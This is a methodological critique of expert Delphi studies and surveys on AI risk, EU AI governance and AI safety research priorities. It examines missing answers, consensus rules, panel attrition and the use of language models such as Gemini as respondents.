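The more serious problem is that each risk was, in effect, rated by its own panel. People may study a risk because it worries them, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be more concerned about their own areas. Working on a risk could also make someone less worried, if they learn that popular accounts exaggerate it. Either way, comparing two risks partly means comparing two sets of people. The sets overlap, so Fisher's model for strict and lenient raters could remove some of the difference between them. It could not remove a tendency to rate one's own specialities higher than everything else, because experts rated only the risks they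 claimed to know.

One question did cover all 24 risks, asking experts to choose up to three that most concerned them. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came eighth on this question, but 20th by severity among the people who claimed to know about it. If people who claimed expertise in a risk also tended to fear it more, this group should have ranked it higher than the whole panel did.

This is weak evidence that the specialists are calmer, because the two questions measure different things. One expert who chose overreliance described a slow erosion of judgement that societies would find very hard to reverse. A five-year scale that counts deaths, dollars and violations of rights may give little weight to such harm. Saeri and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and also suggest that risks outside an expert's field may come to mind more easily. A better test would compare answers to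 the same question: how often the 111 experts who claimed to know about overreliance chose it, and how often everyone else did. The data Saeri and colleagues have made public would allow this comparison.

Some experts seem to have left even the question meant for everyone unanswered. According to the supplement, all 272 experts saw it and 21.6 per cent chose dangerous capabilities, but no whole number of people out of 272 gives that percentage (58 would be 21.3 per cent and 59 would be 21.7 per cent). The five highest shares all fit a total of 213, which suggests that about 59 people skipped the question or had already left the study.

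### "Don't know" answers and pre-filled forms

The vulnerability and responsibility scales included a "don't know" option, which the 2020 scoring sheet lacked. This option makes missing answers easier to interpret, but it can also make a panel look more united than it is. Suppose 34 experts see a question, 14 choose "don't know", and 18 of the other 20 answer within a point of the median. If the researchers drop the "don't know" answers, they will report 90 per cent agreement, although only 53 per cent of the experts who saw the question answered within a point of the median. Printing the number of "don't know" answers beside each result would solve this.

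On the severity question, experts could show uncertainty by spreading their points. Someone with no idea might reasonably put 20 points on each of the five levels, giving catastrophe a probability of 20 per cent, almost as high as the panel's average for dangerous capabilities, its most alarming risk. Readers therefore can't tell from an average of such answers whether experts had evidence of serious danger or were just very unsure. Asking experts how confident they were in their whole distribution would have helped.

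The third device made later rounds less work by filling in each new form with the expert's earlier answers. A busy expert could change two answers and leave the rest, and the researchers would still have a complete set. This was probably necessary in a study with hundreds of questions.

The drawback is that an expert who rereads the arguments and keeps a rating leaves the same record as one who scrolls past it. Stable answers in the second and third rounds are therefore poor evidence of settled opinions. The comments show that at least some experts did reconsider. One moved schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to the risks of interacting AI systems after reading other people's comments, and another wrote that they stood by their earlier estimates. A box to confirm each unchanged answer would have recorded this for everyone, but it would have brought back some of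 the tedium. A less tedious check would be to leave a few randomly chosen items empty and ask experts to rate them again.

Pre-filled answers can also keep experts who drop out in the results. The reported group sizes count all 272 experts, so the results presumably include the earlier answers of the 58 who did not finish. Keeping these answers avoids limiting the sample to the most patient experts, but the 58 never responded to the last round of feedback.

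Saeri and colleagues explain their design decisions in a supplement but write little there about incomplete answers. They required at least ten ratings for each risk before treating its results as stable, and every risk met that minimum. They do not discuss imputation or explain how they treated "don't know" answers in the calculations.

### The consensus rule and AI welfare

For vulnerability and responsibility, consensus required at least 90 per cent of answers to be within one point of the median. It also required a minimum share of answers to be exactly on the median, given as more than 60 per cent in the main text but more than 50 per cent in the supplement. An item with 55 per cent of its answers on the median and the rest one point away would meet only the supplement's version of the rule. Saeri and colleagues did not apply a consensus rule to severity because they wanted to keep each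 expert's whole distribution.

The panel reached consensus on 81 per cent of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but only 14 per cent of those with a median of 3. Experts may really agree more about extreme cases. Part of the difference could also come from the scale, since anyone who would have rated above 5 has to answer 5, which puts more answers on the median.

The main figures omit one of the 24 risks, AI welfare, which concerns how people should treat AI systems that might be sentient. None of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale covered harm to an AI system, so experts were told to adapt the human rights column. Many found this difficult. When rating responsibility, some considered harm to AI systems and others considered harm to people. Saeri and colleagues put the AI welfare ratings in the supplement and warned readers not to treat the low scores as a judgement that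 the risk is unimportant.

That was a sensible way to handle a failed question, and more open than deleting it. But AI welfare still counts towards the study's headline finding that all 24 risks had at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The case also shows that a complete set of answers can be less useful than one with gaps. Forty-eight people claimed expertise in AI welfare, and those who answered had to reinterpret the question as something the scale could measure.

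### A policy Delphi on European AI governance

A panel that leaves few items unanswered can still have large gaps in its membership. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues invited 203 experts to a policy Delphi on how the European Union should govern AI, and ran its two rounds between April and June 2024.

| Group | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
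| Policymakers | 5 | 5 |
| Academics | 8 | 6 |
| NGOs and think tanks | 7 | 7 |
| Industry | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 19 |

The totals make the panel look more stable than it was. Only 12 of the 22 first-round respondents (55 per cent) answered the second round, and neither of the two industry respondents did. Seven new people joined in the second round, and Ojanen and colleagues report that 63 per cent of that round's respondents were returning.

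Ojanen and colleagues admitted newcomers deliberately, because a policy Delphi is meant to collect a range of views. They also asked new questions in the second round instead of returning the old ones with full results, so the study can't show whether anyone changed their mind. They saw no systematic difference between new and returning respondents, but with seven people in one group and twelve in the other, only a very large difference would have been visible.

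Most questions used 5-point scales for probability, desirability, importance or agreement. The first round also asked experts to rank options, but several complained that they valued many of them equally, so the researchers dropped ranking from the second round. They also discarded the results of one importance question because some experts had treated it as a ranking and used each number only once.

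Few scores were missing, but one case shows how much the treatment of blanks can matter. To compare ways of keeping AI regulation up to date, Ojanen and colleagues added up the scores each option received, excluding two people who had answered only part of the question. They say in a footnote that including these two would have raised the total for enforcement resources from 80 to 89 and the total for updating the law from 71 to 81, which they took as further support for the result. But a blank counts as zero in a total, so if the two people scored only the options they cared about, including them would have increased the lead of those options even if neither person thought poorly of the others. The average for enforcement resources would have risen only from 4.44 to 4.45.

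Ojanen and colleagues measured consensus on each scaled question by the largest combined share of any two neighbouring answers. A share above 60 per cent counted as low consensus, above 70 as medium and above 80 as high. This rule is generous because it can count people who are unsure about something as agreeing with people who expect it not to happen. For example, 41 per cent of respondents were neutral on whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on large AI models and another 41 per cent thought it unlikely, which the study classes as high consensus.

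Ojanen and colleagues reported disagreements as results. Opinions were divided, for example, on whether international cooperation should focus mainly on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. But their consensus labels don't always match their conclusions. On whether the EU should proactively regulate chips and computing power, 58 per cent agreed or strongly agreed, which they describe as relative agreement although it falls just short of low consensus. They also used the written comments to look for disagreements that weren't visible in the scores. People who gave similar estimates of AI risk were worried about different things, with some focused on harms in the next few years and others on threats to human survival. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis for AI forecasting because they think decision-makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or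 values.

The study's main result is a gap between what the experts wanted and what they expected. Strong global institutions for governing AI averaged 4.38 for desirability but only 2.91 for probability. New forms of citizen participation averaged 4.14 and 2.82. In Gordon and Helmer's automation panel, by contrast, the averages for effectiveness, desirability and probability rose and fell together. The European results show that experts can distinguish what they want from what they expect, at least when political conditions are discouraging enough.

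### Language models in Delphi studies

Because experts have little time, researchers have started to use language models for some of the work. The most modest use is summarising. Saeri and colleagues showed their panel AI-generated summaries of the comments, with the original comments underneath so experts could check them. In one example, on AI systems with goals of their own, the summary covered 12 comments, although 125 people had claimed expertise in that risk. Even a perfect summary would have represented only the few who commented.

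In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to gather evidence, help write the questionnaire and answer it as a separate respondent. A small panel of senior experts answered the same questions, and a human facilitator compared the reasoning. Speed and Metwally both worked at Google, which paid for the study. They tested the method in three stages.

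In the first, Speed and Metwally tested whether Gemini could reproduce the conclusions of six published expert statements on subjects such as insomnia, concussion and back pain. The results section reports full matches for 38 of 40 conclusions, or 95 per cent, but the discussion gives the figure as 84 per cent of 32. The prompt told the model to use only public sources from before each statement, but the statements appeared between 2012 and 2024, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The model could have learned the experts' conclusions during training, and restricting its sources through a prompt would not remove that knowledge. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model can work out what experts would conclude.

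In the second stage, six sleep specialists and Gemini answered 20 questions about insomnia, taken from one of the same six statements. Gemini agreed with the majority's general direction on 19. On the other, about a newer class of sleeping drug, it endorsed the drugs without qualification, while the specialists were cautious because of the lack of long-term data. The specialists often justified their answers by experience or practicality, which Gemini never did.

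The third stage applied the method to endurance running and strength training, with six senior experts and a single round for each. For running, Speed and Metwally report consensus on 132 of 143 items. For strength training, they classed all 159 items as some form of consensus, but only 60 met the standard for strong consensus. Another 94 were "conditional", meaning the ratings varied but the facilitator judged that the experts' reasons could be reconciled. The distinction is useful, but the total alone would mislead readers about how far the experts agreed.

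None of this shows that a language model reduces dropout. Panellists can't drop out between rounds when there is only one round, and Speed and Metwally also paid their experts. A fair test would randomly assign experts to a Delphi with or without the model's help, keep the rounds and payments the same, and count how many returned. The running study also surveyed less experienced practitioners. Its methods section lists eight of them, but its results mention three, with no explanation for the difference.

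A language model could also hide missing expertise. In the running study, Gemini chose the neutral or unsure answer much less often than the experts did. If a facilitator used such a model to fill in an item that nobody felt qualified to score, a confident score would replace a useful warning that the panel lacked expertise. Speed and Metwally largely avoid this problem by keeping Gemini's answers separate from the panel's, and any study that uses a model as a respondent should do the same.

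AI forecasting is a harder subject for a language model than sleep medicine because there is less settled evidence to draw on. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) justifies the Delphi method by arguing that past data are no longer a good guide when a system changes quickly. That is a reasonable argument for asking experts, but a weaker one for asking language models, because they learned from text written in the past.

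*AI-assisted Real-Time Spatial Delphi* (Calleo, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) adds AI models to a real-time format for questions about places, such as how a region might develop. Because the real-time format has no separate rounds, there are fewer points at which panellists can drop out, whether or not AI is used.

### A research-priority survey without feedback

Researchers can also ask about research priorities directly, without Delphi rounds. O'Brien and colleagues did this in a survey on AI reliability and security, which ran from December 2024 to March 2025. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one of 105 research areas. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise from 20 broad ones, then scored the areas within them. They could answer "I don't know" or skip an area.

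| Subject of study | Raters | Items | Average raters per item | Share of possible ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecasting, 2020 (importance scores) | 12 | 66 | 7.7 | 64% |
| AI risks, 2025 (claimed expertise) | 272 | 24 | 96 | 35% |
| AI reliability and security, 2024–25 | 53 | 105 | 5.2 | 10% |

O'Brien and colleagues had more than four times as many raters as the 2020 study but fewer per item, because they spread them over a longer list. While the survey was still open, they looked at the early answers and invited another 45 experts in the categories with the fewest responses. The 2020 facilitators could hardly have done this, because they had already invited everyone they could identify. O'Brien and colleagues still had to drop 29 areas from the ranking because two or fewer people had rated them on one of the scales.

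That rule keeps an area from topping the list on an average of only two scores, but one did so on an average of only three scores. The top area was forecasting which new abilities will emerge as AI models grow, a topic close to the 2020 agenda. Three people scored its importance, all giving it a 5, and four scored its tractability, with an average of 4.25, so the product was 21.25. At least one person scored the area's tractability but not its importance. If one more person had given it a 1 for importance, the average would have been 4 and the product 17, level with the area in 15th place. If that extra score had been a 3, the area would have dropped to about fifth.

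The sixth-ranked area, detecting abilities that AI models hide or that nobody has measured, had 16 raters on both scales and a product of 18.59. A funder who wanted a dependable result might reasonably prefer it to the first-ranked area.

The experts also had reasons to favour their own subjects. O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited researchers whose papers they had chosen to represent each area, then asked people to rate the fields they knew. Because the survey was anonymous, they could not check whether respondents had rated their own work more highly. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or more on both scales, which O'Brien and colleagues treat as a sign of broad optimism. This result is not very surprising, because most researchers would probably say that something in their own field is both important and likely to make progress.
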